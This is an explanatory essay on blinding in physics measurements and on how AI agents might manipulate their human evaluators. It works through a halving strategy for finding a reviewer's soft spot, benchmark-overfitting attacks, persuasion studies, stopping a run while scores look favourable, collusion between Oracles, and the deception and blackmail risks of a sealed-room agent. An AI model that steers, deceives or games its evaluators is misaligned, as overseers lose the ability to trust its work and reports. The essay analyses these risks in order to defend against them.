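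Even so, the blinding worked. The team found the fault, decided how much sky to remove and checked that decision, all without knowing which catalogue was true. The search took extra work because the blinding altered the galaxy shapes, which were also the best place to look for the fault. How much extra is hard to say, because nobody ran the same search unblinded. A secret shift applied only to the final S8 would have left the shapes open to inspection, but anyone with the catalogue could then have calculated the true S8, by accident or on purpose.

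### What may change after unblinding

Once a team has seen the answer, its choices are no longer blind, and some problems become visible only then. Klein and Roodman's advice was to keep working but to state which changes came late. KiDS-Legacy shows what this looks like in practice. Before unblinding, the team had finalised the analysis, written up results for all three catalogues, and put the paper through internal review. Only the discussion and conclusions remained. An appendix lists what happened next:

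| What the team did after unblinding | Had it planned this beforehand? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated the main results with updated error estimates | Yes | Negligible |
| Fixed a typing error that had put uncalibrated shapes into a side test | No | The test's two results moved from 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations apart |
| Investigated why the result differed from the survey's earlier one | No | No change to the method |

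Nobody had noticed the typing error during the blinded stage, including the review. Blinding does not protect against this kind of error, since the side test gave a plausible result with or without it. The correction also happened to improve the agreement, and readers should be most suspicious of changes in that direction. The appendix gives both numbers, so readers can see that the change was small and that the main result didn't depend on it.

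The investigation was more delicate because the result had prompted it. Earlier KiDS results had disagreed with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, but the new result agreed to within 0.73 standard deviations on the team's preferred measure. To find out why, the team reanalysed its older data with the new methods. Improved estimates of the galaxies' distances reduced the old disagreement to 2.08 standard deviations, and a larger set of galaxies with well-measured distances reduced it to 1.61. The last step, adding the newly surveyed sky, lowered it from 1.40 to 0.73.

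Wright and colleagues concluded that better distances and chance differences between parts of the sky explained most of the shift. They found no sign of a significant bias and did not change the method. When a search for errors begins after unblinding, blinding can't prevent stopping bias, but it does let readers know what the answer was before the search began. Here the blinding worked, and the disclosure lets others check that the later work didn't undo it.

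### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. The neutrinos travelled from CERN, near Geneva, through about 730 kilometres of rock to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. The difference was 6.0 standard deviations from zero, so random variation could hardly explain it.

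The physicists blinded the analysis by calculating the travel time as though the equipment were still set up as it had been in 2006, leaving out later measurements of the delays in its cables and electronics. The neutrinos then appeared to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, a figure that did not reveal their true speed. When the analysis was complete, the team applied corrections totalling 987.8 nanoseconds, which left an early arrival of 60.7 nanoseconds. This blinding was weaker than adding a secret random number, since a colleague who knew the new delays could have worked out the answer. Nothing suggests that anyone did, and physicists were unlikely to have steered towards this result.

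The error was in the clock. A satellite receiver on the surface sent a timing pulse every millisecond through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to the experiment's master clock underground. In 2006 the team had measured the delay as about 40,996 nanoseconds, and a different method gave the same figure in 2007. When physicists measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. Someone had not plugged in the fibre properly, so less light reached the circuit at the far end and the circuit responded late. The master clock therefore ran 73 nanoseconds behind, and every neutrino's time stamp was too early by the same amount.

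Blinding could not have exposed the loose fibre, because it shifted every arrival time equally and so put the same error in the masked result and the final one. Collecting more neutrinos wouldn't have helped either, because the average of the team's roughly 16,000 was already precise. Two national measurement institutes had calibrated the satellite link between the laboratories, but the fault was further along, in a part the team had last measured before the fault developed.

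Even a test designed to challenge the result had the same fault. CERN normally produced neutrinos in pulses 10.5 microseconds long, so the physicists couldn't tell when any one neutrino had set out and had to match the pattern of arrivals to the shape of the pulse. Critics might reasonably have suspected this statistical step, so in the autumn of 2011 CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, and the team timed 20 neutrinos individually. This removed the statistical step but kept the same fibre and clock. As with the two Dark Energy Survey catalogues, agreement between the two methods ruled out only errors they didn't share.

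*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (Giacomelli, 2012) gives a member's account of what happened next. When the Bologna group corrected for the fibre, the neutrinos appeared to travel slower than light, as if they were heavy particles. Subtracting 73 nanoseconds from their original 60.7-nanosecond lead makes them about 12 nanoseconds late. A young colleague said, "let us hope that there is not a second error". A few days later, a Strasbourg group found that the time stamp on a test signal depended on when the signal arrived within the detector's 0.6-second recording cycle. The clock's oscillator was off by 0.124 parts per million, which made time stamps up to 74 nanoseconds late by the end of a cycle. This error had partly cancelled the fibre error.

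With both corrections, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a random uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and about 8 more from the equipment. This is consistent with the neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

Expectations helped OPERA's physicists find a real mistake. The original uncertainties combine to about 10 nanoseconds, so neutrinos arriving 12 nanoseconds late would not have been a striking anomaly. The physicists kept looking because they didn't believe the answer, and a blinded team would not have had that reason to continue. But checking a result because it seems wrong can also lead to stopping bias, and OPERA's corrected answer was the one everyone expected.

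The correction is credible because much of the evidence for it does not depend on how fast neutrinos should travel. Physicists compared the arrival times of cosmic-ray particles that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. Only about two suitable particles arrived each week, but several years of data showed that OPERA's clock had shifted in August 2008 and stayed wrong until the end of 2011. In May 2012, CERN sent short pulses again, and OPERA recorded them with both its usual electronics and a new timing system. The neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, and other experiments at Gran Sasso found the same.

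OPERA's blinding worked, but it could not prevent the error because it protected the calculation and the fault was in the hardware. The team's caution helped more. In the original paper, they offered no theoretical explanation of the result and said they would keep looking for unknown errors.

### A secret mass and the strength of gravity

Blinding can also end in a disagreement that it cannot settle. The gravitational constant, or "big G", sets how strongly any two masses attract each other. Physicists have been measuring it for more than 225 years, yet recent results differ by about one part in 10,000, more than their stated errors can explain. Stephan Schlamminger of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent ten years repeating a measurement that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures had made in France. If he could reproduce its value, physicists might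 be closer to explaining why the results differ.

The apparatus is a torsion balance. Four metal cylinders sit on a disc that hangs from a thin strip, and four larger cylinders stand around them on a carousel. The outer cylinders attract the inner ones and twist the strip, and the physicists calculate one value of G from the amount of twist. In a second method, they apply a voltage that holds the disc still and calculate another value of G from that voltage.

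Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously nudge his result towards the French one. Like the Irvine group in 1985, he used a secret mass to hide the answer. He asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses, so the calculated G would be wrong. Abbott sealed the number in an envelope.

In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked a subtle effect of air pressure, so he postponed the opening. The delay is perhaps the clearest example in this story of how blinding helps. He couldn't have been avoiding an unwelcome answer, because he didn't know what the answer was. If he had thought of air pressure after opening the envelope, nobody, including Schlamminger, could have been sure why he had kept looking for errors.

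He opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, in front of an audience at a conference in Colorado. He knew both the French value and his own scrambled one, so he could tell that the secret number had to be fairly large and negative for his result to match the French one. It was, and he felt relieved. But over the course of the day he realised that the number was too large, and that his value of G fell well below the French one.

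The team spent nearly two more years on analysis before publishing in April 2026. NIST's announcement gives G as 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235% below the French value. The abstract in NIST's publication record for the paper, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026), instead gives 6.67366 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 0.0281% below. It states an uncertainty of 0.00020 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 0.003%. With either value of G, the gap from the French value is roughly eight or nine times NIST's own uncertainty.

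The published value is not purely blind, because the team knew the answer during its last two years of work. But any temptation in those years would have been to move towards the French result, and the two results still disagree. Blinding worked here in that it makes wishful thinking at NIST an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, though it can't show which laboratory is wrong, or whether both are.

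According to *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026), NIST used the French bureau's own balance, which moved to the United States in 2016 and which the team then modified. An unchanged flaw in the balance should have affected both measurements in much the same way, so the gap more likely comes from something that differed, such as the modifications, the surroundings or the way each team handled its data. The material of the masses is an unlikely cause, because NIST got virtually identical results with copper and sapphire. The gap may also be related to the two methods of measuring G. In the French data, the twisting method gave a value 106 parts per million higher than the voltage method, and the NIST results differ in the same direction. However, the uncertainty on the French difference is 104 parts per million, so it could easily be chance.

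## What does waiting until a run ends take away from a system that steers its evaluator?

Delayed inspection prevents an agent from using the engineer's reactions to choose its next move, but the agent can still influence her through the finished work. How much a delay helps therefore depends on how much the agent would have needed to learn from her reactions.

### An evaluator with one of 16 soft spots

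Suppose every engineer who might review the code has one of 16 equally common weaknesses. One engineer trusts any work that comes with a long list of tests, while another relaxes when the author admits to a few small faults. The framing that matches an engineer's weakness wins her approval however bad the code is, and the other 15 have no effect on her. The closing summary has room for only one framing.

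Under live inspection, the agent needs only four yes-or-no reactions to find the right framing. It writes a progress note that briefly mentions eight of the 16 candidates. A mention doesn't win approval, but the engineer responds more warmly if her soft spot is among the eight, so her reaction rules out half the candidates either way. The next note mentions four of the remaining eight, and so on. After four notes only one candidate is left, and the summary succeeds every time.

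Under delayed inspection, the agent has to choose a framing without seeing how the evaluator reacts. It succeeds 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

Live reactions are useful to the agent even when some are misleading. If each one is misleading 10% of the time, all four are right in 66% of runs, and the agent still succeeds about ten times as often as it would by guessing. How the agent uses the reactions matters more than how reliable they are, since an agent that tests a single framing in each note learns much less from four reactions and succeeds only 5 times in 16.

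The example overstates the benefit of delay because it assumes that the agent knows nothing about its evaluator beforehand. Real evaluators have a lot in common. Suppose 70% of engineers are swayed by long lists of tests, and the agent knows this from its training. It can then use that framing in a delayed submission and succeed 70% of the time without seeing any reaction. If one framing works on every evaluator, the delay makes no difference.

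| Soft spots among engineers | Success after four live reactions | Success of one delayed submission |
|---|---|---|
| 16, equally common | 100% | 6% |
| One shared by 70%, and the agent knows which | 100% | 70% |
| One framing works on everybody, and the agent knows it | 100% | 100% |

The agent can also use verdicts to rebuild the loop across runs. Suppose the soft spots are equally common again, the same engineer reviews every run, and the agent learns only whether each run passed or failed. It can try one framing per run and cross off those that fail. It has an even chance of succeeding within eight runs and will fail at most 15 times. If the engineer also returns written comments, her remarks on passing mentions in each summary could narrow the options as quickly as live reactions did, and the fifth run would be certain to succeed. The delay would then only have slowed the loop from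 hours to days.

Assigning a new engineer to each run would help if the engineers' soft spots were unrelated, because the agent could learn nothing about the next engineer from the last one's verdict. It helps much less if 70% of them share a soft spot. Suppose the agent doesn't know which one that is, and the other 30% of engineers are spread evenly over 15 other soft spots. Its first submission has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. But once a framing passes, there is a 70% chance that it targets the shared soft spot, and if it passes with a second engineer, that chance rises to 99%.

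This can only happen if something carries the verdicts from one run to the next, which could be the agent's own memory, the project files, or a developer who keeps the versions that pass. Training on the verdicts has the same effect more permanently. A company could also prevent this by keeping all verdicts from the agent and its developers, but then nobody could use them to improve the agent.

### Why every returned score gives something away

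Machine-learning researchers face a version of this problem when they test models. They usually set aside some data, called a holdout set, to check whether a model works on examples it hasn't seen. If they test a model, adjust it based on the score and test it again on the same data, later scores become less trustworthy. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what goes wrong when people choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

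*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that requires no skill at the task. Entrants label a set of items as 0 or 1, and the organiser scores them against hidden labels. The attacker submits many random lists of labels and keeps those that score above 50%. Each of these lists matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, though she can't tell on which items. She then takes a majority vote of these lists on each item, which adds up their small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, a rough calculation gives the combined list a score of about 61%. She would still score 50% on new items, because she has learned only about the answers to this test.

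The amount of feedback limits how much damage of this kind is possible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analysis that goes wrong with probability at most β for any input fixed in advance. It proves that if the input instead depends on *k* bits of information about the hidden data (*k* yes-or-no answers), the probability of going wrong is at most 2ᵏ × β.

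The proof counts the possible patterns of answers, and it applies equally when the hidden thing is an evaluator's soft spot. Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 patterns, so an agent that reacts to them in effect has 16 plans, one for each pattern. The chance that at least one plan would work is at most 16 times the chance for a single plan. In the example, a single plan works 1 time in 16, so two reactions allow at most 25% and four allow 100%. The halving strategy achieves exactly these rates. Richer reactions weaken the protection faster. Two marks on a five-point scale can form 25 patterns, already more than the number of soft spots, and a paragraph of comments can form vastly more.

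Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to reuse a holdout set safely, called Thresholdout. The analyst finds a result in her own data and asks whether it holds in the hidden data. If the two values agree to within a small threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, Thresholdout only confirms her result. If they disagree, it returns the hidden value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering. The number of questions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden data, as long as few enough of them reveal a disagreement. An engineer could do something similar with a private set of tests. As long as her results matched the agent's, she would tell it only that they matched.

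The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy for competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, no matter how many entries someone submits. For *k* submissions and *n* hidden items, the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). When Blum and Hardt ran their attack against both using 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. The Ladder also gave nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard on 1,785 submissions from a real competition, so honest entrants would have lost little.

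This protection weakens when one entrant can pose as many entrants. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If fifty copies of an agent shared notes, they would amount to fifty accounts.

This protection also weakens when the evaluator reports on several qualities at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes an attack on four benchmarks for language models. The attack submitted random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker learned the task-by-task results of any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. The combined entry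 ranked first on the reused benchmark but not on fresh data in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% of trials with task-by-task results. Task-by-task feedback reveals more because an entry can earn it without setting an overall record. An engineer who comments separately on speed, readability and test coverage gives this richer kind of feedback.

These are worst cases, and the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. Ordinary reuse seems to do much less harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than the theory suggests, and Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 competitions that found little serious inflation. Blum and Hardt suggest that most people respond only to clear improvements on their previous best, so they behave as though they were using the Ladder. That may not hold for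 agents that try to find out how a test is scored, as those in OpenAI's July evaluation did.

Even a perfect mechanism guarantees only that a reported score is close to what the same work would earn on fresh data from the same source. If 70% of engineers have a weakness for long lists of tests, work that exploits it would pass with 70% of new engineers, and the Ladder would score it accordingly. Limiting feedback stops a system from learning the quirks of one evaluator or one test, but doesn't protect against weaknesses that evaluators share.

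### Does a chatbot persuade better than a finished text?

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of which kind of weakness matters more, because several compare a chatbot, which can respond to people, with a fixed text. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. Others read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

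Those percentages imply that the written messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points. Removing the conversation reduced the effect by about a third.

Even that third may have little to do with the model's ability to react, because the conversations averaged seven turns and let the model present far more material than fits into 200 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points, while information about the participant added only 0.43 points in total. An agent can still include as many claims as it likes in a report that is read after a delay.

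A follow-up project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), separated the quantity of text from the chance to react. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. One condition held the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 51 words that took about 92 seconds to arrive. In an earlier round, its unrestricted replies had averaged 294 words and begun almost instantly. The restricted AI had almost as many turns as the unrestricted one (6.4 against 6.5), and so about as many chances to respond to what people wrote, but it moved opinions 4.2 points less and lost its entire lead over the debaters.

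Some trials have found no clear advantage for conversation over written messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration (1,862 people) and schools (1,819 people). Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to them, or had a six-turn conversation in one of two styles. All of these moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no reliable difference between them. The American studies could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, and the 41% gain in the British result would add only about 1.2 points to a 3-point effect, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

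Written material did at least as well as conversation in a trial about vaccination. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents whose children were not known to have had the vaccine. Some parents read official health material for at least three minutes. Others spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that knew their main reason for not vaccinating. Compared with no message, the written material raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. One version of the chatbot raised it by 0.48, and another, instructed to keep its messages short, raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, only the written material still had an effect. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, which makes the comparison a little less certain.

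The best evidence that interaction itself matters comes from a very small study. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a game. Afterwards, 79% of the 14 people in the chat group said the topic now seemed more important to them, compared with 29% of the 14 in the essay group. But only 29% of each group said they were more likely to act. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compared seven one-shot set-ups with five interactive ones and found no significant difference, although twelve set-ups are too few to rule one out.

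On this evidence, preventing a model from reacting removes between none and about a third of its persuasive effect, far less than in the example with 16 equally common soft spots. Most of what persuades people seems to work on many of them, and a finished text can include it.

Feedback given after a conversation has had mixed results. In the 2026 project, 43 debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. Their performance improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on similar records from 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for freely available models, but only 0.63 for the leading commercial ones. Verdicts returned after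 each run may therefore be more useful to an AI system than to a person.

### Why an engineer is not a voter

Political persuasion is an imperfect stand-in for expert review. Most political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments measure how far people's opinions move but can't show whether people were misled. The participants were mostly members of the public with nothing at stake, who spent a few minutes on the subject and had no source besides the model for many of its claims. An engineer reviewing code can run it, and she has a reason to check it because she is responsible for what happens if it fails.

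Access to a person also gives an AI less influence in everyday life than it would in a review. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since the policy never came up in conversation for 40% of the first group. An agent under live inspection doesn't face that obstacle, because every progress note is about the work the engineer will judge.

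Unlike a political chatbot, a coding agent can also change the work being judged. Once it has seen that the engineer skims long batches, it can put doubtful code in a long batch. None of these experiments measures this kind of adaptation, so they may understate what a delay takes away from the agent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* comes closer to expert review, because its questions had right answers. In that 2024 study, language models argued for competing answers in front of human judges who knew less than they did. Judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or could question the debaters. They were less accurate when they heard from only one model, because a model arguing for the wrong answer often misled them. An engineer who waits until a run ends and then reads one agent's summary still has no opposing model to point out what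 the summary omits.

### Stopping at a flattering moment

Delay can also prevent a bias that involves no persuasion, in which someone watches results fluctuate and stops when they look good. Suppose a company compares its coding agent with an equally capable rival on a growing set of tasks. Its statistical test, if run once at the end, would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the company tests every eight hours and stops as soon as it finds a difference, it has five chances to be wrong in a 40-hour comparison.

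*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the resulting error rates for medical trials that compare two treatments at equally spaced intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of finding a difference that isn't there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five independent tests would produce at least one false finding about 23% of the time. The figure here is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. It still rises with each added look, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* points out that a false finding becomes certain with unlimited looks.

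Early looks have benefits. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which up to five looks raised the rate of false findings to 14.3%, but it adds that repeated looks also make researchers more likely to detect a real difference. In medicine, an early look can spare patients an inferior treatment. Statisticians can compensate for several looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, if they plan the looks in advance.

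A single inspection after the run brings the error rate back to 5%, but only if the agent cannot choose when the run ends. A coding agent that can see its own test scores and decide when it has finished can stop when the scores happen to be high. The engineer then inspects only once, but at a moment the agent chose after checking the scores many times. To prevent this, the company has to fix the end of the run beforehand, at hour 40 or after a set number of tasks, or judge the finished work on new tests whose results the agent has never seen.

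## Can a system be left with nothing to gain from influencing its readers?

Even if an engineer sees none of an agent's work until hour 40, her verdict still decides the agent's reward, so the agent can gain from anything in the finished work that sways her. To remove that incentive, a developer has to change what determines the reward.

### Paying only for work that nobody reads

Write *o* for the finished output. Under delay, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, the agent's expected reward is:

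P(the engineer approves *o* after reading it)

Now suppose that chance selects a small share ε of outputs, which no person ever sees. An automatic check scores these, and every output that someone reads earns zero. The expected reward becomes:

ε × P(*o* passes the check, given that nobody reads it) + (1 − ε) × 0

The engineer's opinion no longer appears in the formula. With invented figures and ε at 1%, the agent's choice between two outputs looks like this:

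| | Sound code, plain summary | Weak code, confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves after reading | 60% | 70% |
| Unread code passes the check | 60% | 10% |
| Expected reward under delay | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Expected reward if only unread work counts | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Delay rewards the confident summary more than the sound code, but under the unread rule the sound code earns six times as much as the summary. Both rewards are tiny, but an agent that maximises reward only cares which is larger. In the other 99% of runs, the engineer reads the work and can use it, and swaying her earns the agent nothing.

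Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this rule for their question-answering Oracle and called the result a counterfactual Oracle. They call hiding an answer from everyone an erasure event. If no erasure happens, the operators shut the Oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer. The shutdown has to come first because otherwise the Oracle could still collect a reward by persuading someone.

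After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score to an honest expectation. A common one is −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the true value and *o* is the answer. Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The best answer is the honest average, 6, which always loses 4 points. An answer of 8 loses either nothing or 16 points, an average of 8.

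This reasoning fails if the answer can change the outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless within a week. The prediction itself may bankrupt the company, and the system then earns full reward for accuracy. A counterfactual Oracle can't gain reward this way, because it is rewarded only when nobody has read the answer, and an unread answer can't move the share price. Its best answer is E(*F* | erasure), the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the prediction.

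### Twenty-six companies and two error curves

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a prediction. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to the sum of 70% of that original figure and 60% of the prediction. If the Oracle predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The Oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased answers.

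The Oracle's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but not when they were public. By the formula, the real profit is 1.3 times a perfectly trained Oracle's public prediction, so the prediction is always too low. Across the 26 companies, this gives an average squared error of about 19, which further training can't reduce.

Removing the motive to influence readers leaves some error in the predictions. An Oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would have answered 10.5 for the same company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That answer would have been perfectly accurate, but only because the prediction raised the profit. The experiment illustrates the definition well but hardly tests the safety claim, because the network output only one number and had no means of persuading anyone.

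Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks hope the answer will prove false. If an Oracle warns that intruders will break into 500 accounts next month, the company can fix the login page and make the warning wrong, without any loss to the Oracle.

### The cost of unread answers

The rule needs a check that works without a reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an Oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. For the login system, automatic tests can show whether a blank password still lets people in, but not whether another engineer could maintain the code. The rule protects the reader by giving the agent a reason to fool the tests instead.

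A person can sometimes check a system's answer without reading it. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a scheme in which people label a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has decided what to do with them. For example, an engineer might list the security faults in a piece of code without seeing the system's list, and a program could then count the matches. The system's wording could not sway her. This works only where good answers resemble each other, so it would not work for a task like writing a login system, where two good versions may have hardly a line in common.

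The random choice also has to be unpredictable. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the design with a familiar kind of machine learning in which training cases are chosen at random. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* likewise separates training episodes, which no vulnerable reader sees, from use episodes, in which people read the answers and the system does not learn. If the system could tell the two apart beforehand, it would have no incentive to answer well in use episodes, when people need the answers but the system earns no reward.

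Feedback is also scarce. With an erasure rate of 1%, a system needs 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000. That may be fine for predicting share prices, but if each question were a 40-hour agent run, the 1,000 erased runs would waste 40,000 hours of work. Raising the rate to 50% would reduce the total to 2,000 runs, but the company would have to throw away half of the agent's work.

Holtman's version avoids the waste by only simulating the erasures. His oracle plans in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, finds the answer that would score best there, and displays that answer in the real world. But the system must predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen without ever having observed this. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them equally little about this one.

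A second Oracle can undo the protection. Suppose investors read another Oracle's prediction whenever the first one's is missing, and it affects profits in the same way. For the company that would have earned 6, the first Oracle learns to predict 4.2 plus 60% of whatever the second one published. If the second learns from the first in the same way, both settle on 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer the design was meant to prevent. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the same question to another Oracle after an erasure. A company can follow that rule but can't impose it on competitors. If two companies each erase 1% of their answers independently, both answers are missing for only one question in 10,000.

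### Answers too short to persuade

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, removes the system's means of influencing its readers but not its motive. People read every answer, but the Oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. At the extreme, it can answer only yes or no. A longer list might contain every message shorter than the shortest one the designers think could do harm.

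Because people read the answer before the reward arrives, this design can handle questions that no program can check. Suppose the Oracle has to pick the most promising of several research projects. The funders could pay for its choice and for another project drawn at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out, even if their judgment is entirely subjective.

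Even a one-word answer can cause the outcome it predicts. If the Oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the Oracle gives it. They also require that the reward for each answer be final before the next question, because otherwise an Oracle could spread a harmful message over several harmless-looking answers.

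Two Oracles could also influence their readers together. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers), but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask each Oracle for half of the answer. This is safe if the designers can verify the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the combined answer, each Oracle may supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from its effect.

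This design suits an engineer who wants the agent to choose among 32 approved settings. It can't help her with a whole login system, because the code alone gives the agent thousands of lines in which to influence her.

### A sealed room with the evaluator inside

In Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who acts as the evaluator. Throughout each episode, the operator reads all the agent's messages, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards in it to zero. The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward.

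The argument depends on the order of events. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after she leaves. By then it has received all the reward it cares about, so gaining money or power outside can't increase its total reward.

But the agent acts on what it believes, and it has to learn how its rewards arise. One theory is that the reward is the number the operator enters. Another is that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone might alter later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the agent's experience. If the agent believes the second, it might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting something in the outside world that eventually changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

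"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" describes an agent that works in a sealed room and could wrongly conclude that its rewards depend on what it causes outside. To prevent this, the agent is made to favour theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks it throughout. The paper proves that, as this preference becomes more extreme, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles permanently on theories in which its rewards don't depend on what it causes outside.

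The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate theories of the dangerous kind always need more memory than the true theory. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer preliminary evidence for this from ten simulated tasks, though they don't claim it is conclusive. The smallest successful network for a task with two state variables had a layer 20 units wide, while two tasks with 24 variables needed layers of 400 and 1,600 units. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the agent takes to become safe, and nobody could run the algorithm because it would have to simulate the whole world many times.

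Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the outside world. The operator's opinion determines the reward while the episode is still running, so the agent can gain reward by influencing her. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has "an incentive to provide a convincing solution", and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. The room also allows live inspection, which gives the agent opportunities to adapt.

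They think people can fix deception in the room by trial and error. If a solution proves faulty, a team can return and ask for the best argument against the next one. They take blackmail more seriously but doubt that it would work, since the operator can defeat a threat to the outside world by doing nothing when she leaves, provided she realises that she can. And if she is deceived about the login system, the faulty code may still go live after the door opens, although the agent gains nothing from the consequences.

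The 2021 paper suggests instead rewarding the agent for influence that makes the operator better informed. The agent writes a text about a possible future event, the operator states how likely she thinks the event is, and the agent's score depends on how accurate her estimate proves to be. A company could similarly score an agent's summary by how well it helps the engineer predict which hidden tests the code will fail.

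### Rating one action while taking another

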